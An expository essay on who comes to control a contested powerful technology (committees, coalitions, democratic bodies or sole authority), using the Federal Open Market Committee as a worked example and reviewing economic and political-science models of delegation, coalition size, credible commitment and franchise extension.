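# Committees, coalitions or democratic bodies: who ends up controlling a powerful technology when control is contested

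## What counts as a settlement, and how its forms differ

Governments, armed services, companies, scientists and members of the public have all claimed a say over atomic energy, communications satellites, deep-seabed minerals, genetic engineering and the internet, and they now make similar claims over artificial intelligence. Most disputes over control of such technologies end, or at least pause, with some arrangement about who decides. Many people expect a few insiders to end up in charge, either on a committee or as a coalition of the powerful, while bodies answerable to the public get little control. That may be right, but testing it requires careful definitions of "committee" and "democratic", because either word can be defined broadly enough to make the expectation true of almost any arrangement.

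Parties *contest control* of a technology when each claims the right to direct it and has some power, even if modest, to obstruct the others. For example, a legislature can withhold money, a company can keep its know-how to itself, engineers can resign, and a foreign state can build its own version. Whoever runs the technology need not settle with a party that claims the right to direct it but has no such power.

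A *settlement* is an arrangement that ends or suspends the dispute over control by fixing who decides what. It can be a treaty, a statute or an informal understanding that everyone keeps to. It need not be fair or permanent, and one party may simply have won. It can also divide control, so that one body chooses what to build and another chooses who may buy it.

### Four outcomes

A *committee* is a small body of named people who make decisions or can block them, and who are appointed to that body rather than publicly elected to it. A company's board of directors is one. A legislature's own committee also fits this definition, but it is an awkward case because its members must eventually face voters. Those voters elected them to the legislature, not to the committee.

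A *coalition* is a group of separate power-holders, such as states, firms or factions, that agree on common terms while each keeps its own resources. In the oil exporters' group OPEC, for example, member governments agree on output, but each controls its own wells. A government that leaves OPEC therefore keeps its oil, whereas a committee member who leaves loses their vote.

In a *democratic body*, the public elects the members, organisers choose them from the public by lot, or the public votes on the question directly. Examples include parliaments, referendums and citizens' assemblies. In a citizens' assembly, organisers draw a group by lot to reflect a population, and the group hears evidence, deliberates and makes a recommendation or decision.

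*Sole authority* is control by one person or office that needs nobody else's agreement. A founder who holds most of a company's votes may have it. So may a president, even an elected one, on matters where no legislature or court can intervene.

Real arrangements usually mix these forms. A parliament has no time to license reactors or set interest rates, so it *delegates* those decisions to a body that acts for it, and usually keeps the right to ask questions. A coalition appoints a committee to run things between summits. Bargaining mixes the forms further, because a party that cannot win outright will often accept a seat, a veto or the right to name the chair. A mixed arrangement can be classified by who has the last word, under the existing rules, on the decision that the parties fought over. This can differ from one decision to the next within a single institution.

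### Five questions

Labels settle little by themselves. Five questions bring out how a given body works.

1. Who appoints the deciders? The chain from voters to a seat may have one link, or four, or none.
2. How do the rules weight their votes? Members may have one vote each. Under *weighted voting* their votes differ in size, often in proportion to money invested or use made.
3. Who can veto? A *veto* is the power to stop a decision without the power to make one.
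4. What must the deciders disclose, and to whom?
5. Who can remove or punish them?

The third question separates advisory bodies from bodies with a veto, which people easily confuse. An advisory body can study, object and recommend, but those in charge can still go ahead, whereas a body with a veto can stop them. A simple test is whether anything has to stop if every member objects. Advice can carry weight, especially when the advisers publish it, but how much depends on how much the people in charge care.

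### What accountability requires

The last two questions concern accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that writers use the word for nearly anything good about government, from openness to low costs, and that this makes it too broad for anyone to check whether an official is accountable. Bovens defines it narrowly. An *actor*, which may be a person or an organisation, must *explain* and justify its conduct to a *forum*, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The forum can ask questions and pass *judgement*, and the actor may face *consequences*.

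Scholars disagree about the last element. Some would stop at reporting and debate, but Bovens insists that a penalty must be possible, even if nobody imposes it, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot formally punish anyone but still get wrongs put right. Consequences include fines, calls for a minister's resignation, ruinous publicity and a forum's veto over the actor's decisions. The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane include markets and peers among the mechanisms that can impose consequences.

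This definition excludes much of what is called accountability. Publishing documents helps a forum do its work, but if no particular forum examines them, nobody has been held to account. Consultation is also excluded, because it comes before a decision and the people consulted do not judge the decision afterwards. Control is broader than accountability, since a superior who gives orders or sets a budget directs other people's conduct without necessarily asking them to justify it. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* uses the term *answerability* for the duty to give reasons. The term is useful because a body can be fully answerable and still face no penalty worse than embarrassment.

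When a group such as a committee makes a decision, outsiders struggle to tell who contributed what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can blame the organisation as a whole, its head, every member equally, or each member in proportion to what they did. Bovens finds the last option fairest, but it requires knowing how each person acted. The reverse problem, many eyes, arises when one actor answers to several forums that apply different standards.

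### A worked example: the Federal Open Market Committee

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) steers US interest rates. It directs the central bank's purchases and sales of securities, and uses them to steer the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. The Committee governs no technology, but the public record contains unusually good answers to all five questions about it. Congress created the Committee in 1933 and completely rewrote its rules in 1935.

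The Federal Open Market Committee has twelve voting members when every seat is full, and seven of them are the members of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors. Under section 10 of the Federal Reserve Act, the President appoints governors to fourteen-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than one term ends in any two-year period. A president who serves four years can therefore expect to fill about two seats, unless governors leave early. The President also picks one governor, with the Senate's consent, to chair the Board for four years.

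The other five voters are presidents of regional Reserve Banks, of which there are twelve, and no elected official directly appoints them. Each Reserve Bank has nine directors, in three classes of three. Commercial banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System elect Classes A and B, according to the Boston Fed's *Board of Directors* page, and the Board of Governors appoints Class C. Under section 4 of the Federal Reserve Act, the Class B and C directors choose the Bank's president for a five-year term, subject to the Board of Governors' approval. Commercial banks therefore elect half of the directors who choose the president.

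Each member has one vote, but the regions do not have equal weight. According to the Federal Reserve's *About the FOMC*, New York always has a seat, Chicago and Cleveland share one, and the other nine Banks share three. Over time, Chicago and Cleveland therefore have half a vote each, and the other nine a third of a vote each. The seven Bank presidents without a vote in a given year still attend and speak. A full Board that agrees can outvote the Banks by seven to five. But governors' seats can be vacant, so the Federal Reserve's *Who is on the Federal Open Market Committee?* lists "up to 12" voters. Two vacancies would leave the Board and the Banks with five votes each.

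The Senate can refuse a governor, and the Board can refuse a Reserve Bank's choice of president, but neither the Senate nor the US President has a vote or a veto when the Committee sets its interest-rate target. The same Act also creates a body that only advises. Under section 12, *Federal Advisory Council*, each Reserve Bank sends one member to a council that may confer with the Board, call for information and make recommendations, including on open-market operations. If all twelve members objected to a rate rise, their objection would not stop it. By contrast, section 12A, *Federal Open Market Committee*, forbids any Reserve Bank to carry out open-market operations, or to decline to, except as the Committee directs.

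The Board must record the Committee's votes and the reasons for them, and include that record in its annual report to Congress. Under section 2B, *Appearances Before and Reports to the Congress*, the chair testifies twice a year, alternating between a House committee and a Senate committee, and also appears before the other one if it asks. A written report accompanies each hearing. The public can often learn who dissented on the day of the vote. Irwin (2026) reported in *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents* that on 28 October 2026 the Committee held its target at 3.75% to 4%, while Lisa Cook and the Cleveland Fed's president, Beth Hammack, voted for a quarter-point rise. Named votes do much to solve the problem of many hands, but only if members vote as they think, and Irwin notes that until 2024 governors had for decades mostly followed the chair.

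The Committee's accountability to Congress is weaker when it comes to consequences. Congress cannot restrict its budget through ordinary appropriations, because the Board covers its expenses with a levy on the Reserve Banks, which the Act does not class as appropriated funds. A governor who has served a full fourteen-year term cannot be reappointed, so senators cannot use the prospect of another term as an incentive. Congress can rewrite the Act, but that is a powerful and clumsy way to impose consequences.

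The President can remove a Federal Reserve governor, but only "for cause". In August 2025 President Trump tried to dismiss Governor Cook over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the Board, which she denies. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that she could stay in office while the litigation continues. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning that the for-cause rule is constitutional, that courts can review a president's claim to have cause, and that a governor must first have notice and a hearing. The justices did not decide whether the allegations amount to cause. The White House then set up a three-person advisory panel, which it called a "committee of inquiry", to recommend an answer. In a reply of 17 November, reported by ABC News in *Federal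 Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026), Cook's lawyer called the panel a front for a decision already made.

The distinction between control and accountability fits this case closely. A president who could dismiss a governor without notice or a hearing would control her. Requiring both lets her explain herself, which brings the power of dismissal closer to accountability as Bovens defines it. But his definition does not require the forum to be impartial, so even the kind of hearing Cook's lawyer alleges could formally satisfy it.

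On the same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court struck down the for-cause protection of commissioners at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Presidents may now generally remove high-level executive officers at will, and the Congressional Research Service describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far. Congress created both bodies, but a trade commissioner who crosses the President can lose the job at once, whereas Cook voted for higher interest rates while a president who wants lower ones was trying to dismiss her. This makes the trade commissioners more accountable to the President, but it is harder to say whether they are more accountable to the public, since a committee whose members all fear one person has moved some way towards sole authority.

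### The claim under test

The expectation that insiders prevail contains two claims, and either could be false even if the other is true. The first is that when parties contest control of a powerful technology, more than half of the settlements give a committee or coalition final authority over the disputed decisions. The second is that in most of those settlements, neither voters nor their elected representatives can remove or punish the decision-makers for their choices.

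Several findings would count against the first claim:

- settlements in which a legislature, a referendum or a citizens' assembly kept the final decision and used it, above all against the wishes of insiders;
- settlements that left one person or office in charge, since a founder or president who needs nobody's agreement is no more a committee than a parliament is;
- counts across many institutions in which elected or broadly representative bodies have the last word as often as small appointed ones.

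The second claim would fail if elected bodies could usually dismiss such committees or cut off their funding over their decisions. It would also be weaker if governments that joined a coalition regularly lost office over the terms they had accepted. By Bovens's standard, a power to punish counts even if nobody uses it, but a power unused for decades is weaker evidence than one used last year.

Some evidence bears on neither claim. Parliaments and dictators both use committees, so finding a committee proves nothing unless it makes the final decision. A public consultation without a vote or a veto is not a counterexample. Committees also run many things that nobody disputes. If they run uncontested technologies as often as contested ones, the first claim could be true, but the contest would explain very little about why committees are in control.

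## Models that predict control by a few

A formal model can show what would have to be true for a few people to win control of a technology, and so what to look for in the case histories, but it cannot show that this usually happens. The models below come from economics and political science, and most were built to study taxes, legislatures and regulators rather than atomic bombs or AI.

### The cost of deciding and the cost of being overruled

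In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how many members of a group should have to agree before the group acts. Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* considers a person who must choose a rule before knowing which decisions will come up. That person faces two costs. The first, which Buchanan and Tullock call an *external cost*, is the harm the person can expect from decisions that others make against their interests. This cost falls as the number who must agree rises, and it is zero under unanimity because anyone can block a decision that would hurt them.

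The other is the *decision-making cost*, the time and effort of reaching agreement. It rises with the number of people who must agree, and very steeply near unanimity. If any 60 people out of 100 can make a decision, they can replace a member who demands too much with one of the other 40. If all 100 must agree, nobody can replace a hold-out, so everyone has a reason to be stubborn. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

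Buchanan and Tullock draw these curves without giving a formula, so the following numbers are an illustration and not theirs. Let *x* be the share of the group who must agree, and let *c* be the cost of deciding relative to the cost of being overruled. Suppose that

total cost = 100(1 − *x*)² + 100*cx*²

The first term is the external cost and the second is the decision-making cost. The total is lowest at *x* = 1/(1 + *c*), where the derivative, −200(1 − *x*) + 200*cx*, is zero. If *c* is 1, half the group should have to agree, and the total cost is 50. If *c* is 4, the best share drops to one fifth, at a total cost of 80, whereas requiring half would cost 125. If *c* is a quarter, four fifths should have to agree.

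The answer is one half at *c* = 1 only because the two curves are then mirror images. Buchanan and Tullock found no reason in their own analysis to single out simple majority rule, and they thought 51 per cent was not much better than 49 per cent.

Urgency raises *c*, because a group that is still bargaining may lose something by delaying, such as a lead over a rival. *Decision Costs in Coalition Formation* lists time and information among eight costs of forming a coalition. Secrecy also makes agreement harder, since each extra person who must agree has to learn the secret and might leak it. But secrecy raises the external cost too, because outsiders cannot object to a decision they have not heard of, and this pushes *c* back down. Insiders at a body such as the US Atomic Energy Commission would feel the risk of a leak much more directly than outsiders' losses.

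Danger alone does not favour a small group. If a technology makes both costs ten times as large, *c* stays the same, and so does *x*. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to demand something close to unanimity where a collective decision could take away their property or basic rights. Their example is a zoning rule in some American cities that lets 20 per cent of the nearby owners block a change of land use. People who thought a technology might ruin or kill them would presumably want at least as much protection as those owners.

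### Any twenty people, or these twenty

Buchanan and Tullock model the kind of rule that lets any 20 people out of 100 decide, so everyone has some chance of being among the deciders. A rule that names the 20 people instead creates a committee and permanently excludes everyone else. For the same reason, they treat control by one named person as a separate case. Such control can be better than letting anyone act for the whole group. If any resident could order street repairs at public expense, the town would spend far too much on roads, and a single road commissioner would cost the average taxpayer less. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter, they accept that dictatorship would be best if only the time and effort of deciding mattered, but add that nobody who expected to be harmed by the dictator's decisions would rationally agree to it.

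The same chapter distinguishes the number of people who must agree from the size of the body. A majority is 51 people in a group of 100 and 501 in a group of 1,000, so the larger group has to do more bargaining under the same rule. But agreement is harder to reach in a group of 51 that must be unanimous than in a group of 100 that needs any 51 votes, because the larger group can turn to someone else when a member holds out. A small committee that requires unanimity can be slower than a bigger assembly that votes by majority.

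The model also doesn't specify which group to count. On the Federal Open Market Committee, an ordinary majority of seven votes out of twelve carries a decision. But interest rates affect all of the roughly 340 million people in the United States, and seven is a minute share of them. For the illustrative formula to give a share that small, *c* would have to be nearly 50 million. The formula is far too crude for that number to mean much, but its size suggests that decision costs alone do not explain why committees have control. Someone has to give them that authority, which needs a separate explanation.

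### Whose costs count

The main objection to the model is to its assumptions about the people who choose the rule. Buchanan and Tullock assume that everyone must accept the rule and that nobody knows which side they will be on in later disputes, which gives each person a selfish reason to care about the losers. They concede that this fails if one group already dominates, because its members would never, on economic grounds alone, choose rules that let everyone else take part equally. But they warn against making too much of this, since people who can move between groups will not stay in the same coalition forever.

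In a contest over technology, though, people tend to know which group they will belong to, such as an army or a trade union. Suppose, in the same illustration, that the choosers count only a fraction *s* of the external cost, because the rest falls on people with no say. They will then prefer *x* = *s*/(*s* + *c*). If *c* is 1 and they count a quarter of the external cost, they will choose one fifth instead of one half. The cost to the whole group rises from 50 to 68, while the cost that the choosers count falls from about 31 to 20.

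One fifth is also the best share for everyone when *c* is 4. Knowing only that few people had to agree, an observer therefore cannot tell whether deciding was really difficult or the choosers ignored other people's losses. Later changes to the rule may help distinguish the two, since a rule that an emergency justified should require more people to agree once the emergency ends.

In *Power and Political Institutions*, the political scientist Terry Moe (2005) complains that rational choice theorists tend to treat institutions as voluntary cooperation that benefits everyone involved. He argues that many institutions are good for some people and bad for others, depending on who had the power to impose their will, and that the losers may never have consented.

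### Why a winning coalition might stay small

Buchanan and Tullock say how many people should have to agree, but not who will team up with whom. The political scientist William Riker addressed that question in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). His *size principle* holds that coalitions shrink to the smallest size that can win.

Suppose five firms must divide 100 units of income from a shared technology, and any three can impose a division on the rest. Three firms that split the money equally get about 33 units each. They leave the other two out because they don't need a fourth firm to win, and adding one would cut each share to 25.

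The strict version of the principle makes demanding assumptions, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle* quotes from Riker. The game must be zero-sum, so one player's gain is another's loss. The players must be rational, have perfect information and be able to pay each other for support. For real social situations that resemble such games, Riker offered a looser version, in which people form coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger".

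The word "believe" matters because an organiser who is unsure of its partners may want a spare one. Suppose that one of the five firms is organising a coalition that needs three votes to win, and that it will certainly stay in and has promised equal shares in advance. If each partner has a 10 per cent chance of defecting, two partners both stay 81 per cent of the time, so the organiser expects 27 per cent of the prize. Adding a third partner raises the chance of winning to 97 per cent but lowers the organiser's expected share to about 24 per cent. If the chance of defection is 20 per cent, a third partner raises the expected share from 21.3 to 22.4 per cent. The organiser gains from a third partner whenever the chance of defection is above one in six. An organiser who is unsure how many votes it needs will also want a margin.

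Coalitions should also be larger when the prize is not fixed. A state outside an agreement on a dangerous technology might cause an accident, sell the know-how or start a race, so including it could make every member better off. Riker's reason for stopping at a bare majority then no longer applies.

The evidence has not supported the strict version of Riker's principle. Russell Hardin argues in *Hollow Victory* that Riker's proof works only for a very restricted class of games, and that roll-call votes in the US House of Representatives overwhelmingly violate the principle. House votes may be a poor test, because many bills benefit nearly everybody and a member can often join the winning side without much reducing what the others get. Still, someone who expects a small coalition to capture a technology should be able to explain what the fixed prize is and why the winners could rely on each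 other.

### Why legislators give decisions away

An elected legislature can also deliberately put a few people in charge. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *Delegating Powers*, compare Congress to a firm that can either make a component or buy it. If members write detailed policy themselves, they must gather the information and trade favours to get a bill through both chambers. If they delegate, officials may pursue their own aims or expand their budgets. Epstein and O'Halloran predict that legislators will choose whichever option does more for their political goals, above all re-election.

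Airline safety is their example of a subject that legislators are glad to delegate. It requires technical expertise, politicians get no credit for preventing crashes, and failures are highly visible. Congress and the executive also want much the same thing, which makes delegation less risky. Tax is the opposite case, because members can use the details to reward particular industries. *Congressional Quarterly* listed 136 major provisions in the Tax Reform Act of 1969, and only three of them delegated substantive authority to the executive.

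To test the theory, Epstein and O'Halloran examined 257 important laws from the decades after the Second World War and measured the share of each law's provisions that delegated authority to the executive. Bills from the House Armed Services Committee delegated the most, and bills from Ways and Means, which handles tax, were among those that delegated the least. Bills on agriculture and public works delegated a good deal, although members are thought to guard those subjects for the sake of their districts. The pattern broadly supports the idea that legislators give up technical subjects, but the measure does not show that committees receive the power, because a provision that leaves everything to one cabinet secretary also counts as delegation.

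Their account of military base closures better explains why legislators would want a commission. By the late 1980s many members of Congress wanted to save money by closing bases, but each wanted to protect the one at home. The Democratic majority also feared that a Republican defence secretary would aim the cuts at Democratic districts. In 1988 Congress set up a twelve-member commission to draw up a list. The defence secretary had to accept or reject the whole list. If he accepted it, it would take effect unless both houses passed a resolution against it, which the president could veto. The commission recommended closing 86 bases and realigning 54 more, and the House overwhelmingly rejected a motion to block the list. Congress used nearly the same procedure three more times by 1995.

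Elected politicians gave that commission nearly the last word because they did not trust themselves or each other, which shows that committees don't always have to take power from legislatures. Local interests also influenced the commission's design. One member had a clause inserted that exempted bases whose closure would not pay for itself within six years. His local base, which still contained unexploded Confederate artillery shells, was too expensive to clean up to meet that test.

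The theory suggests that Congress will have trouble holding officials accountable. Congress delegates subjects for which it lacks time, expertise or political will, and Epstein and O'Halloran see no reason to expect it to have more of these when it supervises the officials. The hurdles that make it hard to pass a law also make it hard to overturn what officials have done.

Party conflict affects whom Congress gives power to. Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress delegates less, and attaches more constraints, when the president belongs to the other party. Postell (2023), summarising this research, adds that such a Congress prefers officers whom the president cannot control, while a Congress that shares the president's party delegates broadly to politically accountable ones. Delegating to independent officers has become a weaker option since *Trump v. Slaughter*, because Congress can no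 longer protect most commissioners from dismissal. A hostile Congress might now write more detailed laws instead.

Under this model, legislators and specialists would probably split control of a powerful technology. Safety licensing resembles airline regulation, so legislators should be happy to leave it to specialists. They should be much less willing to give up control of contracts, subsidies and the choice of sites.

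### Delegating to make a promise believable

Giandomenico Majone, a scholar of European regulation, doubts that expertise explains so much. In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (1998), he observes that politicians write very detailed tax law when they want to, and that they can hire experts without giving them any power. He thinks elected governments delegate today mainly because they find it hard to make believable promises. They face another election in a few years and cannot bind whoever wins it.

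Before a company builds a power station, the government has every reason to promise a fair price for electricity. Afterwards the company cannot move the station, and politicians may be tempted to please voters by forcing the price below the cost of supply. If the company expects that, it will not build. An independent regulator makes the promise more credible because its members do not need votes. Some economic historians say this is why nearly thirty American states, where cities had been regulating utilities, created utility commissions between 1907 and 1922.

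The arrangement is meant to keep the regulator at a distance from voters. If an elected government could punish the regulator for setting a fair but unpopular price, the company would be no better protected than before. Majone still wants regulators to give reasons, hold hearings and face judicial review. He counts lost legitimacy as a drawback of delegation, because politicians can transfer their powers but not their democratic mandate. A later article, *Nonmajoritarian Institutions and the Limits of Democratic Governance*, puts a fiduciary principle at the centre of how such bodies should work, which makes them more like trustees than agents who take orders.

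Several findings make the credibility argument look weaker in practice:

- Governments interfere. Majone himself reports that a German economics minister overruled the country's competition authority to allow the merger of Daimler-Benz with the aerospace company MBB.
- Independent agencies can disappear. *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* points to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Congress closed in 1985, and the Interstate Commerce Commission, which followed in 1995.
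- Lawmakers keep a grip on the bodies that are supposed to be free of them. Franchino (2002) analysed 601 provisions of European legislation and found, to his surprise, that constraints on the European Commission went more with delegation for credibility than with delegation for efficiency.

Franchino's result can also be read more favorably, since a rule that ties the Commission to the original promise may itself reassure people. *The crisis of long-termism* raises a newer doubt about whether independent bodies take the long view at all. It argues that the European Union's claims to far-sighted rule look increasingly outdated when its institutions spend so much time on emergencies.

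A more basic objection is that politicians who talk about binding themselves may want to bind somebody else. Nzelibe's *Partisan Conflicts over Presidential Authority* opens with the epigraph "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." A government that expects to lose the next election can create an independent agency to protect its policy from its successors, and describe this as a commitment to investors.

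### Agencies that their enemies helped to design

Moe built a theory of agency design on that suspicion. His chapter *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) claims that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective", as quoted in Wikisum's *Moe*, graduate students' notes that come with a warning about their accuracy.

According to those notes, Moe starts with the interest groups that want an agency. They would like it to work well, but they know their opponents may be in power one day. So they constrain it with detailed rules, keep political appointees to a minimum and send disputes through court-like procedures, which makes the agency harder to capture but also harder to run. Their opponents, who usually have enough votes to demand concessions, ask for rights to appeal and delay, formal assessments of every decision, and ways for politicians to intervene. Presidents,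 who want a bureaucracy they can direct, then add their own controls.

Moe's examples are three American regulators from the early 1970s. One is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which business and organised labour both shaped. Labour, afraid of future neglect, insisted on clumsy devices to force the agency to act, and business had the agency's powers divided among separate bodies. Moe also thinks that the choices made when an agency is created usually matter more than later ones, which would make the first settlement over a new technology especially important. Kelemen, in *The Politics of Eurocratic Structure*, finds many of the same influences on the design of European agencies, so the argument probably applies beyond the United States.

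Moe gives less reason than Epstein and O'Halloran or Majone to think that a committee in charge of a technology will manage it well. He also argues that some hearings, appeals and mandatory reports, which look like ways to make an agency accountable to the public, exist because the agency's opponents hoped to slow it down.

### When each model predicts a committee, a coalition or neither

None of these writers sorted outcomes into committees and coalitions as defined here, so the conditions in the table are inferences from their models.

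| Model | Committee | Coalition | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and Tullock | Agreement is slow or risky compared with the harm of being overruled, and people accept named deciders | The same costs apply, but a few parties hold the resources and will not pool them | Being overruled could be ruinous, so people insist on near-unanimity or leave the activity in private hands |
| Riker | No prediction | Parties compete for a fixed prize and none can win alone | One party can win alone and takes sole authority |
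| Epstein and O'Halloran | The subject is technical, failures are visible and legislators distrust the executive | No prediction | Legislators can hand out the benefits and keep control, or trust a department to decide |
| Majone | Investors or foreign governments need a promise to outlast an election | No prediction, though states that form a coalition may appoint a common regulator | The government's own promise is believable, or nobody needs one |
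| Moe | The winners fear losing power later and need their opponents' votes now | No prediction | The winners need no votes from opponents, and a president keeps direct control |

Under four of the five models, a committee can end up in control, so finding one in charge of reactors or AI systems would not show which of the four is right. The details of the committee's design would be better evidence. A commission that investors asked for and that ministers cannot dismiss would fit Majone's account, while a long list of appeal rights, secured by the industry that fought the law, would fit Moe's.

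## Models of when power is shared widely, and whether sharing lasts

Majone's electricity company will not build because the government may break its promise once the power station is standing. The same problem makes it hard to share power. A strong party can promise weaker parties a say, and may mean it. But if it will remain strong, nobody can make it keep the promise, and the weaker parties know this when they decide whether to accept. Economists and political scientists call this a *commitment problem*.

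The usual solution is for the strong party to give something up, so that it would be worse off breaking the promise later than keeping it. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, use this to distinguish sharing power from sharing money. Oil-rich states in the Arabian Peninsula give citizens well-paid public jobs, and in return the citizens stay out of political organising. Meng and colleagues do not count this as power-sharing, because the jobs give nobody a means of holding the ruler to the deal.

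### England after 1688

In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the English Parliament and its allies replaced King James II with William and Mary. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that the settlement that followed solved a financial commitment problem.

Earlier Stuart kings had been terrible borrowers. In 1617 James I raised nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. When the year was up he paid the interest but demanded a renewal, and the lenders did not get their principal back until 1628. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safekeeping. The Crown would have gained from a good reputation with lenders, but a king short of money in a crisis cares much more about getting money now than about being able to borrow later.

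After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan. Parliament could also audit government spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him. North and Weingast give two reasons why the Crown kept to these rules. Charles I and James II had both lost the throne, so a king had to take the threat of removal seriously. And William wanted a major war against France, which Parliament was willing to fund. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or roughly 40 per cent of national output.

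Parliament had leverage over the king only while he could not raise enough money elsewhere. In the 1630s, new customs duties almost let Charles I govern without calling Parliament. North and Weingast also mention medieval rulers who turned against one source of funds after finding a better one. Edward I, for instance, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale.

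The settlement did not share power widely. Parliament represented people with wealth, so the settlement was closer to a coalition between them and the Crown than to a democratic body. North and Weingast argue that part of the reason Parliament did not then start confiscating property itself is that it could not act alone. Only the Crown could propose spending, only Parliament could authorise it, and independent courts protected private property from both.

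The main historical criticism is that 1688 changed less than this account suggests, and more slowly. The economic historian Gregory Clark argued in 1996 that the Revolution had no visible effect on returns on English land, and that private property had been fairly secure long before. In 2006 Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and volatile for about four decades afterwards. North and Weingast's own figures fit that finding quite well. The government paid 14 per cent on a long-term loan in 1693 and 8 per cent in 1698, and its rate fell to 3 per cent only in 1731, although Holland was already borrowing at 4 per cent around the time of the Revolution. North and Weingast also concede that the later Stuarts managed their finances far better than the earlier ones, and that their own account favours the victors' version of events.

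Hough and Grier add in *England* that North and Weingast ignored the causes of the Revolution, and point to an alliance of merchants and the navy that rose after 1600. If those groups were already too strong for the Crown to rob, the new rules may have reflected their power more than created it. All this makes it hard to believe that a change of rules quickly reassured lenders. It is weaker evidence against the simpler claim that Parliament kept its place because kings at war needed its money.

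### Why an elite might give up its monopoly on the vote

Nineteenth-century elites let poorer people vote, although they could expect those voters to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, explain this with a model of a rich minority and a poor majority. In some periods the poor can revolt. A revolt always succeeds and leaves the rich with nothing, but it destroys part of the economy. The rich can try to prevent it with payments or by extending the vote. The weakness of payments is that the rich will stop them as soon as the danger has passed.

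These numbers are a simplified illustration, not theirs. Suppose a revolt would be worth 30 per period to the citizens. The elite can pay them up to 50 per period, but pays only in periods when a revolt is possible. If that happens in one period out of five, the promise of payments is worth at most 10 per period on average. Citizens prefer the 30, so they will revolt unless the elite offers something better. The vote is better because a majority of voters can then collect 50 in every period, even when no revolt is possible.

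Now suppose threats come in four periods out of five. The promise is worth up to 40, more than the 30 from a revolt, so the elite can keep power to itself. It does not have to pay the full amount, since any payment above 37.50 in each dangerous period averages more than 30. Promises begin to work when threats come in three periods out of five.

These averages don't reflect that citizens who threaten a revolt today are certain to get today's payment. If citizens value each period at nine tenths of the one before, including that certainty makes the two promises worth about 14 and 41 instead of 10 and 40, which changes neither outcome.

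So rare threats of revolt favour democracy. Citizens who can revolt almost any year can demand a new payment each year, so they have less need of a lasting concession, such as the right to vote, than citizens who have only one brief chance. The same reasoning applies to engineers whom a company cannot replace this year but could replace next year. A promise to consult them is worth little, because the company could break it once it can replace them, so they should hold out for a seat with a vote.

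Inequality matters too, because it makes a revolt more attractive. If a revolt were worth 45, the elite's promises would not be enough to prevent it, even with threats in four periods out of five, and the elite would have to concede the vote. If a revolt were worth more than 50, conceding the vote would not prevent it either.

Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why Germany differed from Britain and France. Germany had Europe's largest socialist party and a strong labour movement, yet its rulers introduced a welfare state and kept control, while Britain and France extended the vote despite having weaker labour movements. Germany is an awkward example because its workers already had the vote, but without the power over taxes and spending that comes with it in the model. Men over 25 could vote after 1870, but landlords controlled the voting in the countryside and parliament could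 not appoint ministers.

### Problems with the franchise model

The result is less clear-cut than it looks in the illustration. Suppose again that threats come one period in five, and that citizens expect to get the vote the next time they can revolt. The elite could pay them 50 now and put off giving them the vote until then. With the same discounting, that is worth about 37 per period to the citizens, so they would accept. But an elite that can delay once will want to delay again, and citizens who foresee this will not believe that they will get the vote later. The outcome then depends on how likely they think the elite is to grant it next time. Acemoglu and Robinson have published a correction to the proposition that contains their result, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) discusses that correction.

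The model also assumes that nobody can withdraw the vote. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but new restrictions removed 2.8 million men from the electorate in 1850, and Louis Napoleon staged a coup in 1851. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that coups happen but argue that excluding people becomes harder once they have the vote and parties have formed. Their argument is plausible, but it means that the vote solves the commitment problem only if the new voters can defend it, perhaps years after the original threat has faded.

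Britain's Reform Act of 1832 is one of Acemoglu and Robinson's main examples, and they quote the prime minister, Earl Grey, saying that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misinterpret Grey and make some errors in presenting the evidence. The Act is also a problematic example because, in their model, a reform that keeps the poor in a minority does not commit the rich to anything. The Act produced an electorate of 813,000 and left about 23 million people without a vote. Acemoglu and Robinson say that adding a middle class to the model would allow for gradual reform, but the version they tested against history does not include one.

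Party competition is a rival explanation, especially for the Act of 1867, which a Conservative government under Derby and Disraeli passed after offering a much milder reform. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the Conservatives lost the next election, and that the Act added far more voters in the towns than in the counties, where the party was strong. This is decent evidence that the Act was not a plan to win votes, though the Conservatives may have miscalculated. *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) covers every democratization between 1800 and 2015. Some, such as the Danish king's acceptance of constitutional monarchy in 1848, fit theories of deliberate choice, but most seem less planned.

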